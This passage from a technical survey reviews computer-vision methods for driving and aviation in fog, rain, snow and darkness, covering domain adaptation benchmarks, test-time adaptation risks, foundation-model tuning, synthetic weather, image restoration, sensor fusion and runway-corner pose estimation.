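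*Contrastive Model Adaptation for Cross-Condition Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (Bruggemann, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2023) introduces CMA, which instead uses the pairs to train the network to produce similar features for matching patches of the bad-condition image and the clear one. It also pushes the features of different patches apart, because otherwise the network could give every patch the same features. CMA needs only a trained segmenter and the target images, so it suits a company that has bought a model without its training data. CMA raised SegFormer's score from 59.4 to 69.1.

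This gain depends on comparing matching patches, not just on having the clear photographs. On the validation images, CMA scored 60.1 without the comparison and 67.2 with it. Mixing the clear photographs into the training set without matching them gave 60.3, and adapting first to them and then to the bad images gave 61.5. Künzel and colleagues obtained 70.5 on the test set with BTSeg, which has a similar aim but does not need the step that pushes patches apart.

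### The scores in 2026

By 2023, Refign with HRDA had scored 72.1 on the ACDC test set. Two methods from 2026 score only slightly higher. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HeuSCM, which builds on Refign and scored 72.9. It adds a small network that monitors the segmenter's progress and ranks the classes. The ranking determines which source regions to paste into the target images. On the validation images, this raised the score from 71.1 to 72.7.

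*Ultra* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 73.0. It trains the segmenter together with a second network that restores the degraded image. Each network supplies features to the other, which creates a new risk that errors will feed back between them. The restorer may add a kerb that is not in the scene, the segmenter labels it, and the label leads the restorer to draw it more clearly. Ultra therefore simulates one training step with the exchanged features and one without them, and weakens the exchange if it does not help.

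This mechanism accounts for little of the score. With the smaller DAFormer network, the starting version of Ultra scored 65.0 on the validation images and the full version scored 65.6. Li and colleagues trained each version of their own method three times and found standard deviations between 0.2 and 1.4 points. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.6, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.85 (√2 × 0.6), so a gain of 0.6 could easily be luck.

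ICM, the method of Li and colleagues, has the highest score, 75.7. Within one image, ICM copies patches that the teacher labels confidently over uncertain patches of the same class, such as clear road over slushy road. It then trains the student to give the same labels as before. In the repeated runs with DAFormer, ICM raised the average from 62.6 to 64.5, a gain too large to attribute to chance.

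ICM's headline score is 5.3 points higher than the 70.4 that MIC, the method it extends, reached with an older network, but most of that difference probably comes from DINOv3, the network ICM uses, which was pre-trained on web-scale image data. ICM itself adds between 1.3 and 2.0 points to a version of MIC that uses DINOv3.

Night remains much harder. HeuSCM and Ultra both reached only 52.8 on the Dark Zurich validation set, just above the 52.5 of InforMS, a method from 2023. Part of the gap from 73.0 is due to the choice of images, because HRDA scores 42.1 on the 50 validation images and 55.9 on the 151 test images. But HRDA's test score is still 12 points below its score on ACDC, where only a quarter of the images show night. Li and colleagues suspect that ICM is also weaker in severe darkness, where sky and vegetation are hard to tell apart. They attribute most of its improvement to fog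 and snow.

Adapted detectors have made less progress. Wang and colleagues added Ultra to 2PCNet, a method for adapting detectors from day to night, and trained it with labelled clear images from BDD100K and unlabelled images from ACDC. The mAP on ACDC rose from 16.6 to 18.9. For small objects, such as distant pedestrians, it rose from 6.0 to 7.7, which is still low. With another method, Instance-Warp, overall mAP rose from 17.9 to 18.8. There is no source-only score or supervised reference for the same set-up, so the share of the gap that these detectors closed is unknown.

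### How an adapted model can beat its reference

With the old DeepLabv2 network, Ultra scored 58.6 and HeuSCM 58.7. Both exceed the 55.3 of the supervised reference from 2021. Putting Ultra's score into the formula gives

$$\frac{58.6 - 38.0}{55.3 - 38.0} \approx 119\%$$

The more likely explanation is that the reference was trained on less data and with an older recipe, not that ACDC's labels make a model worse.

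The 2021 reference trained on ACDC's 1,600 images, while Ultra also used the 2,975 labelled training images of Cityscapes. This difference in training data matters most for rare classes. On motorcycles, the reference scored 26.5 and the source-only model 26.2, so ACDC's labels hardly helped, probably because they include few motorcycles. HeuSCM scored 29.3 on motorcycles and 50.7 on bicycles, where the reference scored 44.2.

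Newer methods also train differently. Ultra, for example, uses large crops of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, 60,000 training steps and extra sampling of rare classes. Such choices can raise scores as much as adaptation does. When Künzel and colleagues trained the source-only SegFormer at full instead of half resolution, its score on ACDC rose by 8.7 points, half the size of the whole gap in 2021. An adapted model trained at full resolution would therefore appear to close much of the gap even if its adaptation had no effect.

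A fair reference should have the same network, starting weights, resolution, number of steps, source images and target images as the adapted model, and differ only in having labels for the target images. The source-only model has to follow the same recipe. In an invented example, if Ultra's recipe gave DeepLabv2 a source-only score of 45 and a supervised score of 66, Ultra's 58.6 would close 65% of the gap, which is a strong result but far from 119%.

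Wang and colleagues report no such reference for either method, so it is unknown how much of the gap the best methods of 2026 close. The same caution applies to ICM. Its score of 75.7 is higher than the best supervised score in the ACDC paper, 75.0, but that score came from HRNet, an older network without DINOv3's pre-training.

### Other places and mixed weather

Good scores on ACDC's test images do not show that a model copes with bad weather elsewhere. The test images come from different places than the training images, but both sets were recorded in the same country with the same camera. Each recording also shows only one kind of bad condition, although real nights are often wet as well as dark.

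Bruggemann and colleagues therefore assembled the Adverse-Condition Generalization (ACG) benchmark from four other datasets. It contains 922 images from Europe and North America, of which 121 show fog, 225 rain, 276 snow and 300 night. The night images include combinations such as snow after dark. All the adapted models in this table used ACDC as their target, and none trained on ACG:

| Model | ACDC test | ACG fog | ACG night | ACG rain | ACG snow | ACG all |
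|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer, source-only | 59.3 | 54.1 | 28.0 | 47.6 | 41.3 | 40.2 |
| DAFormer | 55.4 | 52.6 | 21.5 | 47.5 | 33.6 | 40.1 |
| HRDA | 68.0 | 60.0 | 27.1 | 56.2 | 43.3 | 48.9 |
| Refign | 65.5 | 54.2 | 37.8 | 56.2 | 49.3 | 48.1 |
| CMA | 69.1 | 59.7 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 52.2 | 51.3 |
| BTSeg | 70.5 | 61.4 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 50.4 | 51.8 |

The gains on ACDC carry over to ACG. CMA scores 9.8 points above the source-only SegFormer on ACDC and 11.1 points above it on ACG, while HRDA scores 8.7 points above it on both. But HRDA's overall gain on ACG does not extend to the night images, where it scores slightly lower than the source-only model.

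The three methods that use a clear view of the same place gained about 10 to 12 points at night. One plausible reason is that models make the most wrong initial predictions in the dark, so correcting them helps most there. Even so, a night score of 40 is poor, roughly 20 points below the same models' scores in rain.

ACG is less conclusive about mixed conditions. It groups clear nights and snowy nights together, so a model could improve only on the clear ones and still gain several points. The fog images are also a weak test of new places, since two of the source datasets, Foggy Zurich and Foggy Driving, come from the same region as ACDC. Bruggemann and colleagues checked for duplicate images, but the streets may still resemble those in ACDC. No ACG scores are available for HeuSCM, Ultra or ICM. The two Wang papers do test their Dark Zurich models on another small set, Nighttime Driving,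 where both score 59.3 compared with 54.1 for HRDA.

Adaptation to one condition sometimes helps in another. Sakaridis and colleagues tested a version of MGCDA adapted to Dark Zurich's night images and never trained on ACDC. It scored 11.8 points higher than the unadapted RefineNet at night, 7.2 higher in snow and 1.6 higher in rain, but 0.5 lower in fog. Both datasets come from Switzerland, so some of the gain in snow may reflect familiar surroundings.

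### Adapting while the car drives

All these methods finish training before the model goes into a vehicle. In test-time adaptation, the model keeps training in use, on the images it has to interpret. Continual test-time adaptation does this indefinitely as conditions change, for example from fog to sun and then to night. The attraction is that nobody has to collect images of every kind of weather beforehand.

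The best-known method, TENT, minimizes the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how undecided they are. For class probabilities p_c at one pixel, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

TENT leaves most of the network alone. It changes only the normalization layers, which rescale each channel of features to a standard range and then apply a scale γ and a shift β:

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

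For each batch of new images, TENT recalculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ, measures the average entropy and takes one gradient step on γ and β.

Whether TENT helps depends on the network. In tests by Bruggemann and colleagues, it raised DeepLabv2's score on ACDC from 39.5 to 49.0, more than FDA did, without using any source images. SegFormer's score barely changed on ACDC (59.4 to 59.3) and rose by about a point on Dark Zurich (41.7 to 42.8). One likely reason is that DeepLabv2 normalizes with averages stored from clear images, which are wrong at night, while most of SegFormer's layers calculate theirs from the current image.

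Even in the successful case, DeepLabv2's score for sky fell from 76.2 to 61.8, while its score for people rose from 21.3 to 55.0. These tests measure adaptation to a fixed, varied collection of images, not to months of driving, in which each frame is nearly a copy of the last and one kind of weather may persist for weeks.

Adapting a model over a long period can cause forgetting or collapse. After three weeks of fog, the parameters suit fog, and the model may do worse on the first clear morning than it did before adaptation. Collapse can occur because entropy measures the model's confidence, whether or not its predictions are right. A pixel with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.67, and one with 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06, even if the favoured class is wrong. A model that labels every pixel "road" with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the best possible value,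 so an engineer who monitored only confidence would think the model was improving.

Bruggemann and colleagues warn that a model adapting without labels can easily drift and unlearn important concepts. CMA guards against this by freezing the layers that assign classes. It also uses pseudo-labels that the original model produced once, before adaptation, and only for the 20% of pixels with the most confident predictions. A car could also return to its factory parameters at intervals, or skip updates when an image looks unreliable. All these measures reduce the risk of drift by limiting how far the model can adapt.

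The harder problem is that test results may no longer apply once the model's parameters change. Suppose a manufacturer tests a model on 10,000 labelled night scenes and finds that it misses 5% of pedestrians. After a month of updates, the car runs on different parameters, and its miss rate could be 4% or 15%. Keeping the parameters close to the originals does not guarantee a similar miss rate, since a slight change can push a barely detected pedestrian's score below the cut-off.

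If each car adapts its own model as it drives, a thousand cars on different roads will end up with a thousand different models, and each would need its own tests. After a crash, investigators would have to recover the model's exact parameters at that moment, or every image that had shaped them. A manufacturer can avoid this by collecting unlabelled images from the fleet, adapting one model offline and testing it in every condition before releasing it to all the cars. The cars then take weeks instead of minutes to adapt to new weather, but they all run the model that was tested.

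## Pre-training, synthetic weather, image restoration and extra sensors

Unsupervised adaptation needs images of fog, snow and darkness from roads like the ones where the car will drive. Engineers can instead start from a network already trained on far more varied images, add artificial weather to clear photographs, clean up each image before recognition, or install extra sensors that don't rely on visible light.

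### Tuning a pre-trained model on clear-weather labels

A vision foundation model is a large network that is trained on a huge, varied image collection before being given a specific task. DINOv2, the most common choice in this research, was trained on 142 million unlabelled images. Its training pushes the network to produce similar features for different crops and recoloured versions of the same image, so the features come to depend more on objects than on lighting.

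To build a segmenter, engineers add a small network, called a head, that turns these features into classes, then train on the 2,975 labelled clear-weather images of Cityscapes. They can train the whole foundation model along with the head (full tuning), freeze the model and train only the head, or freeze the model and insert small trainable modules between its layers.

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Rein++*, present a module of this last kind, Rein-G. If f_i is the output of layer i, the next frozen layer receives a corrected version:

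$$f_{i+1} = L_{i+1}(f_i + \Delta f_i)$$

To calculate the correction, Rein-G compares the features of each image patch with a set of learned vectors T_i, called tokens:

$$S_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f_i\,T_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{c}}\right)$$

Here c is the number of features per patch. Each row of S_i contains the weights of the tokens in one patch's correction, so a patch of road and a patch of cyclist can receive different corrections. Rein-G then discards the first token, so the remaining weights can add up to almost zero. A patch whose features are already suitable can then stay nearly unchanged.

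Rein-G saves parameters by storing each layer's tokens as the product of two thin matrices. For 100 tokens with 1,024 features each, this takes 100 × 16 + 16 × 1,024 = 17,984 numbers instead of 102,400. In total, Rein-G trains about 3 million parameters inside DINOv2-Large, compared with 304 million for full tuning.

Wei and colleagues trained several foundation models on Cityscapes in all three ways and tested them on ACDC's validation images. The table gives the mIoU:

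| Foundation model | Fully tuned | Frozen | Rein-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 68.9 | 71.5 | 71.9 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 69.0 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
| Radio-Giant | 70.9 | 64.1 | 72.2 |
| EVA02-Large | 69.4 | 59.1 | 67.9 |
| CLIP-Large | 63.2 | 56.0 | 63.4 |

Full tuning of DINOv2 gives worse results than freezing it, which Wei and colleagues attribute to overfitting. In a related test that trained on computer-game images, full tuning fitted the training images best but did worse than Rein-G on real streets. Training on a few thousand clear images can apparently overwrite some of what the model learned from 142 million images in pre-training. But this doesn't hold for every model, since freezing EVA02 lowers its score by 10 points, and full tuning of EVA02 beats Rein-G on ACDC.

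### Scores by condition

*Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is about weather forecasting, but it includes a side test on Cityscapes-to-ACDC that compares several ways of tuning DINOv2-Large. Full tuning scored 80.9 in fog, 74.4 in rain, 70.5 in snow and 52.4 at night. The frozen model did better than full tuning at night, and AdaptFormer, a small module, did much better in snow.

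Later methods add more machinery. *Causal-Tune* (2025) splits the features into frequencies and filters out the lowest and highest, on the theory that these carry most of the weather's influence. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vireo*, add a second frozen model that estimates depth, since the shape of a street does not change after dark, and also use text descriptions of the classes. Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, combine frozen CLIP and DINOv2 features in a method called SIFR. None of these models trained on ACDC images:

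| Model | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large, frozen | 79.1 | 68.0 | 69.3 | 54.3 |
| DINOv2-Large, fully tuned | 80.9 | 74.4 | 70.5 | 52.4 |
| DINOv2-Large with AdaptFormer | 80.3 | 74.6 | 74.8 | 53.8 |
| Causal-Tune | 81.3 | 75.2 | 75.4 | 56.2 |
| Vireo | 82.3 | 76.3 | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| SIFR | 83.7 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 57.9 |

SIFR, from October 2026, has the best fog score. Bai and colleagues also present it as the best in snow and at night, but their ACDC comparison leaves out Vireo, which beats SIFR in every condition except fog.

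Pre-training seems to help most at night. CMFormer, a 2024 segmenter without a foundation model, scored 77.8 in fog, a few points below DINOv2, but 33.7 at night. Every model in the table still does worst at night.

Differences of two or three points between these methods mean little. ACDC has 406 validation images, or about 100 per condition, and small design choices change the scores a lot. Replacing one standard frequency transform with another in Causal-Tune lowered the rain score from 75.2 to 69.2 but raised the night score by 0.9. Filtering out only the low frequencies improved the night score by 1.4 points over the unfiltered model but lowered the fog score by 6.3. Causal-Tune also compared cut-off frequencies by their ACDC scores before settling on the default. A method that uses labelled target images to choose its settings is no longer pure domain generalization, even if it never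 trains on those images.

Scores on ACDC's 2,000 test images look quite different. The table combines the results that Wei and colleagues and Leta and colleagues report for these images. LiDSeg is the segmenter by Leta and colleagues that lost little accuracy in simulated fog.

| Model | Training on ACDC | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGFormer | none | 69.9 | 72.0 | 68.6 | 52.7 | 67.2 |
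| Rein-G | none | 76.4 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 70.6 | 77.6 |
| HRNet | with labels | 74.7 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 65.3 | 75.0 |
| LiDSeg with PIDNet | with labels | 74.0 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 64.6 | 75.1 |

The validation and test sets differ in difficulty, since LiDSeg's night score is about 55 on the validation set and 64.6 on the test set. Some published comparisons probably mix the two, because the papers on Causal-Tune, Vireo and SIFR all list HGFormer with exactly the scores that Wei and colleagues give for the test set. Rein-G's row also needs checking, because later papers list its 70.6 and 79.5 as an earlier version's scores in snow and fog.

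If the row is right, a model that trained on no ACDC images beats HRNet, the best supervised model of 2021, in every condition. It also beats Li and colleagues' adaptation method, ICM, which scored 75.7 using both a foundation model and unlabelled ACDC images. Wei and colleagues' own adaptation method, Rein-A, scored 8 points more than MIC, or about 78.4, which is less than a point above Rein-G. Unlabelled images of the target conditions seem to add little when the starting model is this good, although Rein-A and Rein-G may not use the same foundation model.

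### Whether the bad weather was unseen

A web-scale image collection is bound to contain fog, snow and night, although papers in this field describe ACDC's conditions as unseen. If one in a thousand of DINOv2's pre-training images showed fog, there would be 142,000 foggy images, compared with 400 in ACDC's training set. Wei and colleagues call such conditions underrepresented in the pre-training data, which implies that the data include some examples.

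Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025) write in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* that older methods tried to extract weather-proof features from the labelled source images, while newer ones try to preserve general features the model already has and use the labels mainly to teach it the task. They also criticize older methods that added extra real photographs, because this makes comparisons unfair and avoids the problem the field set out to solve. The same objection applies more strongly to pre-training on 142 million images.

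These models have had no labelled examples of bad weather. Their scores show that someone with clear-weather labels and a good foundation model can get a useful segmenter for fog. The scores are much weaker evidence that the model would work in conditions rarely pictured on the web, such as freezing rain on a windscreen at night. A direct test would be to remove the bad-weather pictures from the pre-training set, retrain the foundation model and measure how far the scores fall, but this would be very expensive.

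A model that is robust to weather can still be weak against image noise. In tests on artificially degraded Cityscapes images, Rein-G scored 79.5 in the strongest fog but 6.2 with the strongest Gaussian noise, while the older HGFormer scored 27.2 with the same noise. Darkness makes real images noisy, so this weakness could matter for cameras cheaper than the one used for ACDC.

### Foundation models for detection

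Detectors also benefit, though again least at night. *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses DINOv2 to adapt a detector from Cityscapes to ACDC. The detector's mAP50 was higher than an earlier method's by 9.5 points in rain, 6.3 in snow, 4.0 in fog and 1.9 at night.

Grounding DINO, a pre-trained detector that takes class names as text, needs no street labels. According to *Beyond Boundaries* (2025), it scored 34.3 mAP on Foggy Cityscapes without further training. The paper's method combines it with a detector trained on clear images. On ACDC's night images, the method's ResNet-50 version scored 23.0, less than half its score in snow.

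A foundation model can also label training data. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) used the segmentation model SAM3 to draw boxes on real bad-weather images, then trained the much smaller YOLOv8 on them. The largest gain, about 33% in mAP, came on residential streets in direct sunlight. An unlit highway was the hardest scene for every model. YOLOv8 did not copy all of SAM3's mistakes, and in one foggy scene it left out a vehicle that SAM3 had wrongly marked. But if the annotator cannot detect a pedestrian in the dark, that person goes unlabelled and training treats the spot as background.

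### Synthetic weather as training data

Adding synthetic weather to a labelled clear-weather photograph produces a bad-weather image that keeps the original labels. For fog and rain, engineers can use the physical simulations described earlier. Night is harder to simulate because, although darkening a photograph and adding noise is simple, a convincing night scene also needs headlamps, lit windows and street lamps, and a daytime photograph doesn't show where their light would fall.

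Generative models imitate photographs of bad weather and darkness instead of simulating the physics. Older ones translate a clear image directly into a foggy or dark one. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt, a layout or an existing picture. *AutoAWG* (2026) converts clear driving video to show fog, rain, snow or night. It produced foggy and snowy video for nuScenes, a dataset that contains no scenes of either.

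A generator may alter the scene as well as its appearance. If it moves a kerb by 20 pixels, the old label is wrong there. Schwonberg and Gottschalk describe two ways to avoid this. DGInStyle gives a diffusion model a map of the classes and has it generate a matching image. CLOUDS uses a language model to write descriptions of traffic scenes, generates images from them, and labels the images with a teacher network. The first method depends on the image matching the map, and the second on the teacher's labels being correct.

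Generated images bring modest measured gains on real bad weather. Trained on Cityscapes and tested on ACDC's validation images, DGInStyle scored 61.0, compared with 59.7 for HRDA without generated images. Frozen DINOv2 scored 71.5, so choosing a better starting network improved the score far more than generating images did.

The two approaches also overlap. PASTA is a simple augmentation that randomly alters an image's frequencies, the high ones most. In tests by Wei and colleagues, it raised the fully tuned DINOv2-Large from 68.9 to 71.2 but barely changed the frozen model, which went from 71.5 to 71.4. Adding artificial variety to training images seems to help mainly by protecting features that full tuning would otherwise damage.

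The strongest evidence for synthetic fog comes from LiDSeg. Leta and colleagues trained versions of it on Foggy Cityscapes alone and tested them on two sets of real fog photographs. On Foggy Zurich, the version with BiSeNetV2 scored 53.5, against 46.8 for the best earlier method in the comparison, even though that method had trained on unlabelled Foggy Zurich images. On Foggy Driving, the scores were closer, at 50.4 and 49.9. The earlier method also used an older network, so not all of the improvement comes from the synthetic fog.

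Too much synthetic weather in training can hurt performance. Xu and colleagues added artificial blur, darkness, snow, haze and glare to the clear images in their training set. Altering half of them raised the validation score from 65.7 to 66.4, but altering all of them lowered it to 64.5. They suspect that altering every clear image made the training set too different from images with real damage.

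### Restoring the image first

Instead of training the network to handle fog, one can try to remove the fog. If the brightness of the fog L and the transmission t are known, the fog equation can be solved for the clear image:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{I - L\,(1-t)}{t}$$

Dividing by t restores the contrast but multiplies the sensor noise by the same factor. At 100 m in fog with a visibility of 150 m, t is 0.135, so both grow 7.4 times. The picture looks much better to a person, but the ratio of contrast to noise is unchanged.

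Information theory puts this more generally. If x is the damaged image, y the correct labels and g any restoration method, the mutual information MI, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, satisfies

$$\text{MI}(y;\, g(x)) \le \text{MI}(y;\, x)$$

A restored image cannot contain more information about the scene than the damaged one. Restoration can still help a detector by making the input look more like its training images. This probably explains why a dehazing filter reduced the driving model AutoVLA's collisions in foggy simulations. Restoration helps less when the detector was trained on foggy images.

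Restoration can also destroy information. Most restoration models train to minimize the average error over all pixels. A pedestrian 17 pixels high and 6 wide covers about 0.005% of a 1920 × 1080 image, so a model can smooth the person into the background with almost no increase in that error. The detector then misses the pedestrian, even though the image looks cleaner.

In experiments, making images look better has not always made them more useful for perception. Pham cites a 2024 study by Gupta and colleagues that compared training detectors on real bad weather, training them on synthetic weather, and denoising the images first. Visually restoring the images did not necessarily give the best detection. Xu and colleagues found in 2026 that adding a restoration stage before their segmenter made it perform worse.

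Newer restorers therefore train partly on the errors of the recognition network, which penalises them for erasing a pedestrian. LiDSeg uses restoration only during training, when one branch of the network reconstructs the clear image from the foggy one. This pushes its features towards whatever the two images share. Leta and colleagues remove the part that outputs the image after training, so restoration takes no time in the car. Without the reconstruction task, the same network's average score on Foggy Cityscapes fell from 75.4 to 66.7, and its score on ACDC's validation images, after further training with ACDC labels, fell from 73.6 to 67.0.

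Leta and colleagues expect this exercise to help least at night, partly because LiDSeg corrects features by turning whole channels up or down, which suits night images less well. A dark image also contains little fine detail to reconstruct, so the network learns little from the exercise.

The explanation is plausible, but LiDSeg scores 0.7 points below HRNet both at night and in fog, so the gap isn't specific to night. The reconstruction exercise also used only foggy images, so poor results at night could reflect a lack of training on dark ones.

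### Unseen scenes in the UG2+ challenge

Xu and colleagues developed their segmenter for the 2026 UG2+ challenge, which uses the WeatherProof dataset. WeatherProof pairs clear and degraded images from fixed outdoor cameras in several countries. The challenge has 513 training scenes but only 38 test scenes, and all the test scenes come from places the models have not trained on.

SegFormer-B5, which has 82 million parameters, lost about 16 points between the validation and test scenes. The segmenter that Xu and colleagues built on SegMAN-S has 31 million parameters and lost only 6.5 points, from 66.4 to 59.9. The two models score almost the same on the validation scenes but are 10 points apart on the test scenes, which show new places, so validation scores alone would have been a poor basis for choosing between them.

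Xu and colleagues attribute the result to how they trained the smaller model. It scored 62.9 on the validation scenes when trained on both clear and degraded images, 61.2 with degraded images alone and 59.3 with clear images alone. Starting from a network already trained on ADE20K, a general collection of labelled scenes, added 2.1 points, the largest gain from any later step. Drawing equally from every scene added 0.7 points, because some cameras had supplied 15 frames and others more than 600.

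The conclusion that larger models perform worse is less certain, because SegFormer-B5 is the only large model with a test score and it differs from SegMAN-S in design as well as size. Validation gains also did not always carry over to the test scenes. Extending a small correction module from two stages of the network to all four added 0.7 points in validation but nothing in testing.

Chai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge*, report much higher scores with a frozen DINOv2. Training on labelled clear images gave an mIoU of 0.69, and adding the degraded images without labels raised it to 0.79. Averaging predictions over altered copies of each image brought it to 0.80. But the paper gives identical values for a second measure, the Dice score, which is impossible for results like these. For any class,

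$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}$$

so the two agree only at 0 and 1. If 0.80 is really the Dice score, the IoU is about 0.67, close to the validation score of Xu and colleagues. Chai and colleagues also chose their validation images at random from the training set. If frames from the same camera ended up on both sides of that split, the score says little about new places.

WeatherProof has limited relevance to driving. Its ten classes include tree, road, stone and three kinds of terrain, but no cars or people. Xu and colleagues also average their predictions over all the frames of a scene, which works for a fixed camera and a still landscape.

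### Lidar, radar and thermal cameras

If fog or darkness has removed a pedestrian from the camera image, the system needs another source of information to detect them. Lidar times the reflections of its own laser pulses, so it doesn't need daylight.

Fog weakens lidar more than one might expect, because the pulse crosses the fog twice. The share of light that survives the round trip is

$$t^2 = e^{-2\beta d}$$

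In fog with a visibility of 150 m, 14% of a lidar pulse's light survives the round trip to an object at 50 m, and less than 2% survives at 100 m. Droplets near the sensor also send back echoes. Lidar can partly separate these from other echoes because they arrive early, but strong droplet echoes can hide a weak one from a dark coat. Snowflakes produce scattered false points in the air, and a wet road reflects pulses away from the sensor, so parts of the ground disappear from the scan.

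Radar works much better in fog. Car radars typically operate at about 77 GHz, a wavelength of 3.9 mm. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller and barely disturb the wave, although large raindrops are close enough in size to scatter some of it. Radar also measures speed directly from the change in frequency of the echo. However, it captures only coarse detail. A beam one degree wide covers 0.9 m at 50 m, so the radar may not distinguish a person from the parked van beside them.

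Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, so a pedestrian can stand out on an unlit road and headlamps don't dazzle the sensor. Contrast drops when the background is near body temperature or when cold rain has soaked a person's coat. Dense fog blocks much of the radiation because its droplets are about as large as the wavelength. Ordinary windscreen glass also blocks it, so the camera needs a special window or must be mounted outside the car.

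### What fusion can add

Sensor fusion combines these measurements. A common method projects the lidar and radar points into the camera image and uses a network to merge the features at each position. Another runs a separate detector on each sensor's data and combines the bounding boxes.

How much a second sensor helps depends on how often it misses the same objects as the first. Suppose that at night a camera finds 60 of 100 pedestrians and a lidar finds 70. If their misses are independent, both sensors miss 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 people in 100. If the camera also misses everyone the lidar misses, 30 people remain undetected, the same as with the lidar alone. On a dry night the two sensors have different weaknesses, so the result should be nearer to 12. Dense fog degrades both sensors, and faraway people in dark clothes are hard for both to detect, so more of the misses will overlap. Accepting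 a detection from either sensor also lets in the false alarms of both.

A network that merges camera and radar features can learn to rely on whichever sensor is more trustworthy, but only if its training set includes cases where the camera fails. The camera is nearly always good enough on clear days, so a network trained only on clear days gains little from using the radar. Some engineers therefore blank out one sensor at random during training.

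MUSES, a Swiss driving dataset from 2024, contains 2,500 labelled real scenes, recorded by day and night in clear weather, fog, rain and snow. Each scene was recorded with a camera, lidar, radar and an event camera, whose pixels register changes in brightness. Researchers can train the same network with the camera alone and with each sensor added, then compare the scores in each condition. Based on the physics, lidar should add most on dry nights and radar should matter more in fog.

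The MUSES annotators labelled each scene first from the camera image alone and then with help from the other sensors' recordings. If fusion raises the score where the annotators needed that help, the extra sensors have supplied information that the image lacked. A better camera network might have achieved the same gain if the score rises only where the image was already clear enough for a person to label.

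## Runway, taxiway and drone perception

A camera on a landing aircraft has to find a runway several kilometres away, while a car's camera mostly has to find people and kerbs within a hundred metres or so. Even thin haze removes much of the contrast over the longer distance. Labelled images of bad weather are also scarcer for aviation than for roads, partly because flying in such weather to photograph a runway is dangerous. Most of the evidence on weather and light in aviation therefore comes from simulators. However, aircraft carry instruments that measure height, direction and position without a camera, and these can expose some of the camera's errors.

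### From runway corners to aircraft position

In the last stage of a vision-based landing system, after neural networks have found the runway and its four corners, a geometric calculation finds the camera position that would put the corners at those pixels. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, write the last stage as a search for the position p and rotation R that minimize

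$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big\| y_i - \text{project}(\xi_i;\, p, R) \big\|^2$$

Here ξ_i is the known location of corner i on the ground, y_i is the pixel where the network found it, and "project" calculates where the corner would appear from a given position.

A simplified version shows how an error of a few pixels becomes an error in metres. An object of width W at distance d appears fW/d pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The images in *LARD 2.0* are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees, so f is about 887. If the system estimates distance from the width of the runway's near edge, a width error of δw pixels causes a distance error of about

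$$\delta d \approx \frac{d^2}{fW}\,\delta w$$

The sideways position is harder to separate from the aircraft's heading, because turning the camera slightly also moves the runway across the image. But a turn moves both ends of the runway by nearly the same amount, whereas a sideways displacement moves the near end more. For a runway of length L, an error of δu pixels in the offset between the two ends causes a sideways error of

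$$\delta y \approx \frac{d\,(d+L)}{fL}\,\delta u$$

If another instrument supplies the exact heading, the error is only d δu / f. The table gives the effect of a one-pixel error for a runway 45 m wide and 3,000 m long:

| Distance to runway | Width of near edge | Distance error | Sideways error, heading unknown | Sideways error, heading known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 6.7 pixels | 900 m | 20 m | 6.8 m |
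| 3,000 m | 13 pixels | 225 m | 6.8 m | 3.4 m |
| 1,000 m | 40 pixels | 25 m | 1.5 m | 1.1 m |
| 280 m | 143 pixels | 2 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |

A three-pixel error at 1,000 m would therefore put the aircraft's estimated position about 75 m too near or too far, and up to 4.5 m to one side. A real system can do better by fitting all the corners together, and its errors also shrink quickly as the aircraft approaches. The height error follows the same formula as the sideways error, with pitch (the nose-up or nose-down angle) in place of heading.

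Valentin and colleagues warn that the calculation becomes especially sensitive at low altitude, where the camera views the runway almost edge-on. From 6,000 m away, the two ends of the example runway are about 15 pixels apart vertically on a normal three-degree approach, but only 5 pixels on a one-degree approach.

The predicted corners can also be checked for consistency. Four corners give eight pixel coordinates, while position and orientation have only six unknowns, so the corners may not fit any possible view of the runway. Valentin and colleagues reject predictions with a large misfit, adapting a method that satellite-navigation receivers use to find a faulty signal. The check can catch one misplaced corner, but not errors that together resemble a valid view. For example, if all four corners are 5 pixels too far left, they almost perfectly match the view from a slightly turned aircraft.

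### How weather and light affect the corners

Fog hides a runway's far corners more than its near ones. In fog with a visibility of 1 km, a runway 1,000 m away keeps 5% of its contrast, and an airliner flying at 70 metres per second covers that distance in 14 seconds. When the aircraft is 280 m from the runway, the near corners keep 43% of their contrast, but the far corners of a 3,000 m runway keep less than 0.01%. The near corners then leave the bottom of the image as the aircraft descends, so the system may never be able to detect all four corners in the same image.

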